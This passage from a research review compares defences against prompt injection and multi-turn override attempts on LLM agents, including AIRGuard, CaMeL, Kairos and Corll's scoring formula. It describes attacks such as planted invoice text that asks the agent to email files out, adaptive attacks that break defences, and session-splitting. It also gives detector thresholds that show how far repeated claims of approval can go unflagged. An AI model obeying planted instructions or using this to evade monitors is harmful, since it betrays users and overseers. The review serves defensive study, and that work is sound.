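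*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer defence, makes more comparisons. After each tool result, it re-runs the agent under four conditions, changing the user's request, the outside content or both. It combines the scores from several successive tool results, so a gradual takeover can show up even if no single comparison is decisive. When it finds an attack, it removes the injected instructions from the content and lets the agent continue. In tests on AgentDojo with three models, no attack succeeded, the agents completed 76% of user tasks under attack, and the false positive rate was between 2% and 5%.

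### Attackers who know the defence

All the results so far come from fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used a search program, which broke MELON in 95% of cases when it was given the design and in 76% when it was not.

He and colleagues adapted that search to test AttriGuard, giving the search a description of the defence and feedback on which calls AttriGuard had blocked. They ran it on 61 AgentDojo cases, with up to 200 tries at each, against AttriGuard's strictest rewriting. The search succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama, compared with 82% against MELON on Gemini. With 500 tries, its success rate rose to 90% against MELON and stayed at 6.6% against AttriGuard.

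This is much better than most defences have managed, but 6.6% is four successes in 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. All four successes had the same attacker goal, making the agent open a particular website, so the rate would probably change with a different mix of goals. He and colleagues designed both the defence and the test, and other researchers may find stronger attacks.

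### Attacks that change one argument

A planted instruction can alter an action the user requested without adding a new one. If the user has asked the assistant to pay a supplier, the attacker may only need to change the account number. AttriGuard's shadow run will also contain a payment, so the decision depends on the arguments rather than the tool's name. But agents often have to get arguments from outside content. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a transfer to Alice without supplying her account number. The agent looks the number up, and the result has to influence the transfer, but the lookup tool isn't authorised to choose a different recipient.

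Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases to separate what influenced an action from whether the user had authorised it. In each case, the user authorised the same action with the same details, but one detail came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. They measured influence with a score modelled on another defence, CausalArmor, which removes each source in turn to see how much the proposed action depended on it. In all 24 cases, the harmless action looked more like an attack when the detail came from the tool. On average, changing the source of the detail moved the score further than replacing the action with one the user had not authorised.

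They also ran AttriGuard itself on authorised and unauthorised versions of the 24 cases. It blocked 47% of the authorised actions and 36% of the unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks either kind more often. The language model that judges differing arguments blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it checked and 66% of the authorised ones. But 58% of the unauthorised calls matched the shadow run exactly and never reached the judge, compared with 29% of the authorised calls.

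AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents work through 14 complete tasks in which outside text contradicted the user's request. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 24% of runs without AttriGuard and 3% with it. In 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. In the nine runs where it blocked an authorised action, the agent never achieved the authorised outcome.

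Ahad and colleagues also found a flaw in the version they tested, which let 18 of 168 sensitive calls run without the usual check. Two of those calls produced the unauthorised outcome. They reported the flaw, and a small change to the code restored the check. A broader problem would remain even without bugs, because a legitimate action can depend heavily on outside content. They therefore recommend that defences check what the user authorised separately from what influenced the agent.

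## AIRGuard: checking whether the user's task authorises an action

AIRGuard makes the separate check that Ahad and colleagues recommend. It sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes an action, AIRGuard checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy authorises that action's effect. It does not look for planted text or re-run the agent.

In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) aim to prevent what they call authority confusion, in which an agent treats content that an attacker may have influenced as sufficient reason for an action with side effects. Such content may inform the agent's reasoning, but it can't authorise an action. Authority confusion can occur without role confusion, because an agent may know that a sentence came from a supplier's invoice and still act on it.

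In the invoice example, the user asked for a summary, and nothing in that task authorises sending the invoice file to the outside address. This is true even though the address is valid, appears in a document the user told the assistant to read, and may belong to the supplier. A plausible explanation in the invoice, such as a claim that the address belongs to an auditor, doesn't authorise it either.

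Security engineers call the general problem the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a survey of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a case of it. On this view, the harm depends on what the agent has permission to do when the attack arrives, not on how clever the planted text is.

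### What AIRGuard records

AIRGuard translates each proposed tool call into a standard record, so that the same policy can cover a shell command and an email tool. It compares this with a second record, which sets out the authority that the agent holds. For the invoice assistant, the two might look like this:

| Record | Field | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Capability | Send email |
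| Action | Target | The outside address |
| Action | Expected effect | The invoice file leaves the company |
| Action | Influencing resource | The third invoice |
| Authority | Issuer | The user |
| Authority | Subject | This assistant, in this session |
| Authority | Scope | This month's invoices |
| Authority | Lifetime | Until the assistant delivers the summary |
| Authority | Allowed capabilities | Read files, reply to the user |
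| Authority | Default for anything else | Ask the user |

The influencing resource is the content that most directly caused the agent to propose the action. AIRGuard gives both this resource and the action's target a trust label, such as "verified repository" or "unknown web content". A trusted source can make an action less suspicious, but it can't issue authority. If the issuer field names a web page or a tool result, AIRGuard treats the authority as invalid. The authority for a single step can be narrower than that for the whole task, but not wider.

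### How it decides

AIRGuard first checks coverage, which means whether the authority record includes the action's capability and target. For sensitive actions it also estimates the risk as low, ambiguous or high, by considering whether the task needs the effect and whether the action resembles a known attack. The decision is

d = E(covered, risk, history)

where *d* is one of seven outcomes: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine or block. Auditing lets the action through and logs it. Inspection might mean reading a script before the agent runs it, and a sandbox confines the script's effects.

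The email in the example fails the coverage check twice, because the task includes neither sending email nor that address. AIRGuard would therefore ask the user or block the call. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to a colleague, sending email would be an allowed capability, and only the scope field, which would contain the colleague's address, would stop the assistant from emailing the stranger.

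The coverage check and the rule for combining it with the risk estimate are fixed. A high risk estimate can make the outcome stricter, but a low one can't make an unauthorised action authorised. The risk estimate is meant to come from a language model, which planted text might mislead. Surapani and colleagues likewise recommend using risk scores to add scrutiny, never to replace a firm prohibition.

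The fixed check depends on the accuracy of the records it compares. Someone or something has to turn "summarise this month's invoices" into a scope and a list of capabilities, and decide which document influenced the agent. Qin and colleagues define these fields precisely but don't explain in detail how AIRGuard fills them in. If a model does it, the model's mistakes carry over into the fixed comparison.

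### What happens after a refusal

When AIRGuard refuses a call, the agent learns of the refusal and can try something else. In one published trace, the agent had to build a presentation using a script that would secretly insert an extra slide. AIRGuard had allowed the agent to read, write and respond, but not to run programs. It also refused two attempts to read the whole workspace folder. The script never ran, and the agent told the user it couldn't complete the task because AIRGuard had blocked it.

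The attack failed, but the user got no presentation. In another trace, AIRGuard blocked the agent from reading a list of vendors but then let it read seven other procurement files. The agent never produced the misleading vendor ranking the attacker wanted, apparently because of that first refusal. These traces suggest that broad restrictions on capabilities and folders stopped some attacks without AIRGuard having to identify what was wrong with them.

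### Results on two benchmarks

Qin and colleagues used two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 50 harmless tasks and 91 attacks hidden in skills (packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load) and their helper files. DTAP-150 has 50 direct attacks, 50 indirect attacks and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as finance, law and telecoms. A language model judged which harmless tasks had failed because of a clear false block, such as an explicit refusal.

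| Benchmark | Model | Attacks succeed, no defence | Attacks succeed, AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, AIRGuard | False blocks, AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 3.3% | 88% | 84% | 4% |
| AgentTrap | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% | 5.5% | 88% | 84% | 4% |
| AgentTrap | GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% | 8.8% | 94% | 90% | 2% |
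| AgentTrap | GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% | 9.9% | 94% | 94% | 4% |
| DTAP-150 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% | 18% |
| DTAP-150 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% | 18% |
| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% | 6% |
| DTAP-150 | GPT-5.3-codex | 27% | 3% | 90% | 78% | 8% |

AIRGuard only slightly reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks on AgentTrap, but on DTAP-150 it lowered the Claude agents' rate by 18 percentage points. MELON reduced completion further on DTAP-150, to between 42% and 52%. The comparisons on AgentTrap are noisy. With GPT-5.4-mini, more attacks succeeded under MELON (18.7%) than with no defence (13.2%), probably because of variation between runs.

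Putting AIRGuard's policy in the agent's prompt without enforcing it reduced attack success on DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini from 22% to only 17%, compared with 4% for the enforced version. On AgentTrap, 17 attacks against the two GPT models got past the enforced version, 11 of them because AIRGuard didn't recognise the decisive action as dangerous. Qin and colleagues list consistent use of the model-based risk estimate as future work, so these results may reflect the fixed checks more than the full design.

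The AIRGuard paper reports no adaptive attacks. A later test gave much less favourable results, even though its attacks were fixed. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which presents a rival defence called SARA, tests AIRGuard on AgentDojo and an enlarged version of AgentDyn. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AIRGuard lowered attack success only from 15.8% to 13.3% on AgentDojo and from 16.1% to 13.6% on AgentDyn. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, by 7 percentage points on AgentDojo and 10 on AgentDyn.

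SARA's developers had an interest in the outcome, and they may not have configured AIRGuard as its own developers would. Differences between the benchmarks could also explain part of the gap. Many AgentTrap attacks need the agent to run a script, which AIRGuard can stop by withholding that one capability. AgentDojo's attacks often use the same tools as the user's task, such as email or payments, so the defence has to judge correctly whether the task authorises the recipient.

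### CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL enforces the user's authority earlier, before the agent reads any outside content. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A separate, quarantined model reads the outside content and supplies values to the program. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program is written in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call against rules about where the call's data came from.

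For the invoice task, the program would list the folder, open each file, extract the amounts and write the summary. It has no step for sending email, and the text in the third invoice can't add one. With AIRGuard, the planted text can influence the agent, so AIRGuard has to catch the resulting email. CaMeL can't ensure that the extracted amounts are true, so a misleading invoice could still make the summary wrong.

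As in He and colleagues' tests, the guarantee greatly reduces how many tasks the agent completes. *Kairos* (2026), which presents another defence, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. Only 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 38% of harmless tasks, compared with 83% without a defence. AgentDojo also favours CaMeL, because an agent can plan nearly all of the benchmark's tasks in advance.

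### Instructions that the agent needs to follow

AgentDyn tests the opposite case. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. During each task, the agent comes across at least one instruction that is not part of the user's request but helps complete it. For example, a shop may tell the agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's inbox before it can pay, or a code repository may reject an upload with an instruction to download the latest changes first. The tasks average seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

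Some of the helpful instructions look suspicious. In one, a friend emails to ask for a replacement light bulb and supplies a username and password so that the agent can pay from the friend's account. A fraudster could easily write the same email, and whether the agent should comply depends on what the user has asked it to do.

Li and colleagues paired the tasks with attacks to make 560 test cases. The table shows some of their results with GPT-4o, and the result *Kairos* reports for its own system. DRIFT makes an initial plan but can revise it.

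| Defence | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed with no attack | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53% | 56% |
| Protect AI detector | 0.9% | 0% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30% | 27% |
| Kairos | 1.7% | 52% | 37% |

CaMeL and the Protect AI detector stopped nearly every attack but completed almost no user tasks. The detector flagged helpful instructions as attacks, while CaMeL's fixed program couldn't adapt to what the agent found during the task.

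CaMeL's zero may also reflect how Li and colleagues set it up. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. In the SARA comparison, agents using CaMeL completed 25% of 141 harmless tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 49% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 65% and 79% without a defence.

*AutoDojo* also sorts AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. 18 tasks are fully specified, 30 leave open a detail such as a file or an address, and 12 leave open the choice of action. So for most tasks, a monitor could in principle tell from the request what kind of action the user wants, even if the agent has to find the details elsewhere.

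### Where a value came from

A monitor can use a value's provenance (where it came from) as evidence of whether the user authorised it. Kairos checks provenance only for values that steer an action, such as an email's recipient. The email's body may contain text from anywhere, but the recipient must match a value from the user's request or from a source the operator has declared trusted. Claude Code's auto mode also has a configurable trust boundary.

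In the invoice example, the outside address appears only in a supplier's document, so it fails this test. A colleague's address from a trusted company directory would pass. But many legitimate values fail too, because agents often use details from sources that nobody has declared trusted. When Kairos refused every action with a failing value, GPT-4.1 completed only 43% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

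Kairos therefore normally holds a doubtful action and later passes it to a second language model, together with the user's task and the origin of each value. This raised completion to 85% and did not measurably change the attack success rate, which was 2.7%. The fixed rules still released 83% of the actions in harmless runs, so the second model judged only a minority of them.

Matching values also has limits. If the agent reformats an address, Kairos may no longer recognise it as trusted, and if the attacker's value is identical to a trusted one, Kairos can't tell them apart. Qin and colleagues add that good evidence for a value doesn't authorise its use. For example, a recipient's address may be accurate and come from a reliable source in a task that involves no email.

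Like Ahad and colleagues, SARA's developers distinguish between filling in a detail of an action the user authorised and expanding what the user authorised. SARA also records whether a value first appeared inside a request to act. It treats an address in a contact list as ordinary data, but marks the address if it first appears in a request to forward the report. The mark stays even if the address later appears in a harmless tool result. Without this tracking, attack success on AgentDojo rose from 0.06% to 3.4%, while the share of harmless tasks completed hardly changed.

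### Delegated authority and combined actions

The distinction is hardest to apply when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. In one AgentDyn task, the user says that John has sent an email about updating a code repository and tells the agent to follow his instructions. AIRGuard doesn't treat emails as a source of authority, so the outcome depends on how broadly it interprets the user's request. It blocks the update if it reads the request narrowly, but a broad reading lets John, or anyone who can write in his name, do anything with the repository.

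Attackers can exploit that ambiguity. When *Kairos* tested its system against attacks that a language model had rewritten over six rounds, 8.8% succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks that delegated authority to a document, and the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's. The attacker in this test learned only whether each attack had worked, so an attacker who knew the system's design might do better.

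AIRGuard keeps a ledger of actions and decisions to catch attacks spread over several steps. It becomes stricter when the ledger matches a known pattern, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside server. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits an agent's combined use of information to what the original task requires. *Kairos* points out that existing benchmarks don't include attacks made entirely of individually legitimate steps, so there is little evidence of how well any of these defences would handle such attacks.

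## Peak plus accumulation: scoring override attempts across a conversation

An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages in a chat that involves no tools. A user might ask a chatbot to remember a rule for later, say a few messages later that an administrator has approved an exception, and keep returning to the point. No single message would justify a block, but together they amount to an instruction override. A count of suspicious messages ignores the length of the conversation, and ten out of twelve mean more than ten out of four hundred. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proposes a formula that combines weak signals from separate messages into one score between 0 and 1.

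Corll designed peak-plus-accumulation scoring for a proxy, a program that passes an application's requests to a rented model. Every request contains the whole conversation so far, so the proxy can rescan the earlier messages each time. It matches the text against fixed patterns, which takes microseconds. Corll rules out using a second language model to judge the conversation because it would add 100 to 500 milliseconds per request, cost money, and give the attacker another model to inject.

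### Five kinds of override pattern

| Pattern | What the messages do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed role change | Announce that the model now has a different role or mode | 0.5 |
| Planted instructions | Ask the model to keep something in mind and act on it later | 0.4 |
| Claimed approval | Assert that someone in authority has allowed an exception | 0.3 |
| Boundary probing | Ask, often hypothetically, whether the model could get around a rule | 0.3 |
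| Repeated retries | Send nearly the same message again and again | 0.2 |

Corll calls the first of these "role confusion", but it describes what the attacker writes, not the model's error that Ye and colleagues study.

A message's score is the sum of the weights of the patterns it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The proxy detects retries by comparing consecutive messages. It splits each one into overlapping three-word sequences, then divides the number of sequences the two messages share by the number of distinct sequences across them. A result above 0.5 counts as a retry. The proxy ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens in this comparison, because short replies often resemble each other.

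### Why an average fails

The obvious way to combine the scores is to average them, perhaps with more weight on recent messages. In the version that Corll examines, the first message has a weight of 1, the last has a weight of 2, and the weights in between rise evenly. Suppose all four messages in a conversation claim a role change, so that each scores 0.5. Their weights are 1, 4/3, 5/3 and 2, which add up to 6, and the average is

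(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4/3 + 0.5 × 5/3 + 0.5 × 2) / 6 = 3 / 6 = 0.5

The result is the same for any number of messages and any choice of weights. If every message scores *s*, then

Σ(s · w_i) / Σ w_i = s · Σ w_i / Σ w_i = s

If a conversation's score is the average of its message scores, forty claims with the same score count no more than one. The average also can't exceed the highest message score, so if no single message reaches the blocking threshold, the conversation never will. Corll tried this average on nine handwritten attacks with a threshold of 0.7. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user message in them matched a pattern.

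Corll overstates the problem in one respect, by writing that a persistent attack scores the same as one suspicious message in an otherwise clean conversation. If only the last of four messages scores 0.5, the average is 0.17, compared with 0.5 if all four do. Persistence does raise the average, but never above the score of the highest-scoring message.

### The formula

Corll's replacement starts from the highest score and adds to it:

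score = min(1, peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses)

The peak is the highest score of any message. The match ratio is the share of messages that match at least one pattern, and "categories" is the number of different patterns that appear in the conversation. If none appear, the categories term is zero. The formula adds 0.2 if message scores have risen with each of the last three or more messages, and 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of messages are retries. The proxy blocks the request if the conversation's score is 0.7 or more.

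For the four role-change messages, the peak is 0.5, the match ratio is 1 and there is one category:

0.5 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.95

The proxy therefore blocks a conversation that the average would have allowed. A single claim of approval in four messages scores 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41. If one message in four claims approval and another claims a role change, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15, or about 0.88, which includes an increase for variety.

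An attacker can repeat some patterns more often than others before the proxy reacts. With one category and no bonuses, the score reaches 0.7 when the match ratio is at least (0.7 − weight) / 0.45. That is 44% of messages for role changes, 67% for planted instructions, and 89% for claimed approval or boundary probing. A user who claims approval in three messages out of four scores 0.64 and gets through. In a conversation of fewer than nine messages, every message would have to claim approval to reach 0.7, since seven out of eight is only 87.5%.

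The proxy can block some harmless users quickly. The formula applies from the second user message onwards, and one role-change phrase in two messages scores 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.725, so somebody who starts a role-playing game by assigning the model a character could be blocked at the next message. The retry bonus also reaches the threshold by itself, so somebody who pastes in four lightly edited versions of the same paragraph for proofreading could be blocked without using a suspicious phrase.

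The proxy scans tool results as well as user messages, but the formula is poorly suited to detecting the invoice attack. The planted text appears only once, so it would add little to the match ratio even if it matched a pattern, and a plain request to send a file to an address matches none of them.

### Testing it on assembled attacks

Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. It caught 534 of the attacks (90.8% recall) and wrongly flagged 121 harmless conversations (a 1.20% false positive rate). Most of the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The false alarms came from role-play, creative writing with authority figures, and ordinary discussion of what AI systems can do.

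The attack conversations were synthetic. Corll wrote nine by hand and assembled the other 579 from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts, because no public collection of multi-turn prompt injections existed. To assemble them, Corll took 5,529 sentences that belonged to four of the detector's own categories and combined them into conversations that repeated one category, mixed several, or escalated after a harmless opening. The recall therefore shows how well the formula adds up signals that its patterns were designed to find. It doesn't show how many real attackers would produce those signals, and attackers who rephrase their requests may not.

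The choice of 0.45 as the multiplier for the match ratio shows how much the result depends on how Corll constructed the test attacks. Raising the multiplier from 0.375 to 0.4 increased recall from 77.4% to 89.8% and hardly changed the false positive rate. Corll had assembled a whole group of attacks so that every message matched a pattern. When each of those patterns has a weight of 0.3, the change in multiplier raises the score from 0.675 to exactly 0.7, so the whole group crossed the threshold at once. Real users are unlikely to match a pattern in every message.

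The paper describes separate sets of conversations for tuning and final testing. But its chart of the tuning results shows the same number of attacks (588) and harmless conversations (10,066) as the final test, and the same recall and false positive rate at the chosen setting. The two sets may have overlapped, which would make the final figures somewhat optimistic.

Of the 54 missed attacks, 39 used only claimed approval or boundary probing and didn't repeat them often enough. The other 15 had harmless opening messages that lowered the match ratio.

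Recall was zero on two other collections, with both the new formula and the average. One, SafeMTData, contains conversations that move towards a harmful request in small, innocuously worded steps, and the other, from Anthropic, contains social engineering attempts. Every message in both scored zero, so no method of combining the scores could raise an alarm. Corll leaves these collections out of the main results, arguing that pattern matching can't follow a gradual change of topic. That fairly describes the tool's scope, but an operator who wants protection from multi-turn attacks in general should count them. Parapet's *Open-source LLM security*, the home page of the free proxy that includes the formula, advertises the 90.8% and 1.20% without mentioning how Corll assembled the attacks.

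Better detection of single messages would help, since the formula can combine scores from any source. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes a small trained classifier for the same proxy. It caught 96% of attacks in a test of 524 messages, but it misclassifies messages that quote or discuss an attack. Accumulation could make that error worse, because a student who spends ten messages asking about prompt injection would look like a persistent attacker.

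### From 81.5% to 7%

In the main test, 534 of the 655 alarms were real, a precision of 81.5%. Corll concludes that the patterns are specific enough for production use. But attacks made up 5.5% of the test conversations, and they are probably much rarer in an ordinary chat product. If *p* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

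The table applies this to 100,000 conversations, with the recall and false positive rate from the test:

| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (as in the test) | 5,012 | 1,136 | 81.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 908 | 1,190 | 43% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 1,201 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1,202 | 0.8% |

The detector's recall and false positive rate are the same in every row, and only the share of conversations that are attacks changes. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, about 13 of every 14 people the proxy blocks have done nothing wrong. For half the alarms to be real at that attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, less than a tenth of its present value, with no loss of recall.

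The proxy could still use these alarms to trigger a slower, more accurate check instead of a block. That would require the language model that Corll wanted to avoid, but only for slightly more than 1% of conversations.

### CUSUM: a running sum above normal

The match ratio divides by the length of the whole conversation, so fifty harmless messages at the start lower the score of everything that follows. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), an older statistical method, doesn't have this weakness. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. A factory uses it to detect that a machine has drifted slightly out of adjustment, even though each item it makes is still within tolerance. Corll cites CUSUM as one inspiration for the formula.

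Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, apply CUSUM to conversations. They built SafeDream to detect jailbreaks, not prompt injection, but the method works with any risk score. After each user message, and before the model replies, a small network reads the model's activations and estimates a risk *r* between 0 and 1. SafeDream converts this into log-odds, Λ = ln(r / (1 − r)), and updates a running sum:

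G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ)

Here κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and *G* starts at zero. SafeDream raises an alarm when *G* reaches a set level *A*.

Suppose κ is −3, which corresponds to a normal risk of about 5%, and the alarm level is 5. A user sends a series of messages that each have a risk of 0.2. The log-odds of 0.2 are ln(0.25), or about −1.39, so each message adds −1.39 − (−3) = 1.61 to the sum. A second user alternates between messages of risk 0.2 and messages of risk 0.02, which take 0.89 off:

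| Message | Sum with steady risk of 0.2 | Sum with risk alternating between 0.2 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 4.84 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 6.45 (alarm) | 1.44 |

The first user triggers the alarm on the fourth message, although a detector that judged each message separately with a threshold of 0.5 would never have flagged this user. The second user would trigger the alarm only on the eleventh message. A single message with a risk of about 0.88 or more would trigger it immediately.

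The zero in the formula stops the sum from going negative. Otherwise, a user could lower the sum with a long harmless opening and delay detection of a later attack. Because the sum is still close to zero after fifty ordinary messages, an attack that begins at message 51 takes about as long to detect as one that begins at message 1.

SafeDream adds a second test when the sum is high but still below the alarm level. A small model predicts how the next three turns might affect the risk, eight times with messages sampled from known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. SafeDream raises the alarm early if the predicted sum is much higher with the attack messages than with the harmless ones.

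### How early is early?

A jailbreak alarm should come before the model gives a harmful answer. Yan and colleagues measure this as detection lead, the number of turns between the alarm and the first answer that at least two of three safety classifiers judge harmful. On XGuard-Train, their largest collection, SafeDream caught 88.7% of attacks with an average lead of 1.11 turns. Five classifiers that judged each turn separately all raised the alarm, on average, after the harmful answer.

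SafeDream's lead depends heavily on which answer counts as the first harmful one. If a flag from one of the three classifiers is enough, the average lead falls to −1.53 turns. So the alarm typically comes after one classifier has flagged an answer but before most of them have. SafeDream's alarm still came earlier than those of the four other methods in that comparison.

Yan and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Without CUSUM, the false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%, while recall rose to 93.8% and the lead to 1.49 turns. The running sum therefore reduces false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but it also detects attacks later and misses more of them. Even 7.9% is high for everyday use. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1% of SafeDream's alarms would be correct.

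Shuffling the turns lowered the ROC AUC from 0.908 to 0.633, so much of the information was in their order. This supports watching how a conversation develops, but all the experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations. SafeDream also needs the model's activations, so Corll's proxy could not run it on a rented model. The proxy could run CUSUM on its own scores, though it would need a version of them that can be interpreted as a probability.

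Other researchers train a network to combine information across turns. For example, *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary after each turn.

### Conversational Risk Accumulation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls the general problem Conversational Risk Accumulation. A conversation qualifies if it breaks a policy as a whole, each turn looks low-risk when judged alone, and a detector that reads the history could find the violation. The last condition makes the definition depend partly on the detectors available, so a conversation that doesn't qualify today might qualify once somebody builds a better detector.

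The first of three tracked signals is drift, measured as the distance in meaning between the current state of the conversation and its original purpose. The second is the amount of sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, with more weight on details that nearly complete a profile. The third is whether the model refuses less often than it did a few turns earlier. This could reveal a user who is wearing the model down, even if the user's wording never changes.

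A fixed weighted sum of the three signals worked badly, with a ROC AUC of only 0.60 on the researchers' own test conversations, which matched attacks and harmless conversations in length and topic. One cause was that some harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie. They contained more names and places than the attacks, which had fictional targets, so the disclosure signal gave them higher risk scores.

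A small recurrent network that read the signals turn by turn reached 0.993. This fell to 0.829 when the researchers had a language model reword the templates behind the conversations, so part of the first score came from memorised phrases. The network also failed on some kinds of attack that were missing from its training. Its ROC AUC was 0.447 for attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. It was zero for attacks that collect personal details bit by bit, so the network rated every harmless conversation as more suspicious than every one of these attacks.

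Mishra and colleagues then tested the network on 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless chats, all with three user messages. Its ROC AUC was 0.919, which they present as evidence that training on artificial conversations carries over to real ones. But at the threshold they had set in advance, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%. The attacks and the harmless chats also came from different collections, so the network may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that reads the full transcript, had a higher ROC AUC of 0.997.

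The paper uses a measure called time-to-detect to show how much warning a detector gives. It defines this in one place as the number of turns left before the attack begins, and in another as the number left before the conversation ends. The second definition makes more sense, because an alarm can't be a response to an attack that hasn't begun. By that definition, the network's average of 1.83 turns in an eight-turn conversation puts the alarm at about the sixth turn. This isn't comparable with SafeDream's lead, which counts back from the first harmful answer, because an alarm two turns before the end is still too late if the model complied at turn four.

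Conversation length can also distort such tests. In CoSafe, a public collection that Mishra and colleagues also used, every gradual attack has three user turns and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counts turns separates them perfectly. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their near-perfect scores on CoSafe only as a diagnostic.

Their list of threats includes context poisoning, in which a user plants false policy-like instructions in the conversation and later turns rely on them. This closely resembles prompt injection, but their test conversations don't yet include it, so the results show little about how well these signals would detect an override.

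### Magnet: adding up across sessions

All these scores reset to zero when the user opens a new conversation. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a harmful project into pieces and asking for each in a separate session. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared this with making the same requests together, using two harmful projects and nine models. On average, the attacker obtained at least half of the harmful result in 18.7% of runs with a single message, 26% with several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% with separate sessions. Two of the nine models showed little or no increase in vulnerability.

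Magnet is their detector for such projects. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. For a phishing attack, these might include a form that collects passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a website. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain, as a row of ones and zeros. Magnet merges the rows for each user with a logical OR:

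V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n

Suppose an attack has four components, and a user's three sessions give 1000, 0010 and 1000. The merged row is 1010, which contains two of the four components. Magnet flags the user once the row contains a chosen share of any attack's components.

Isak and Dressman do not count repetition, because a user who obtains the same login form twice is no closer to a working attack. In Corll's formula, repetition is one of the main signals, because a user who repeats a claim of authority is putting pressure on the model. Isak and Dressman also ignore the user's stated reasons, since an attacker can easily invent a harmless purpose but still needs the actual components.

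In a test on 336 scenarios, apparently half of them attacks, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6%, and one that judged the 20 most suspicious messages from all the sessions together caught 72.0%. So most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, and Magnet's separate inventory of components added only about five more attacks out of 168. The inventory was more useful when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the detector that used the 20 most suspicious messages, and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

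The reported scores imply that Magnet wrongly flagged about six of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, about one flagged user in 50 would be an attacker. False flags could become more common over time, because the merged row never loses a component. A web developer may ask for a login form in March, an email template in June and hosting instructions in October, all for legitimate clients, and end up with the same row as a phisher. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to attack scenarios had little effect on performance, but that doesn't show what happens to harmless users with long histories.

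Magnet also detects only attacks whose components somebody has listed in advance, and it assumes that the attacker uses one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or IP addresses, but they haven't tested this.

For indirect prompt injection, the monitor would need to record capabilities by the source of the text rather than by user account, because the user is the victim. If a supplier planted instructions in one invoice a month and obtained a different confidential file each time, a record by user would point to the employee who opened the invoices. Recording by source requires the monitor to know which document led to each action.

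## AgentDrift and DriftNet: finding the hijacked steps in an agent's log

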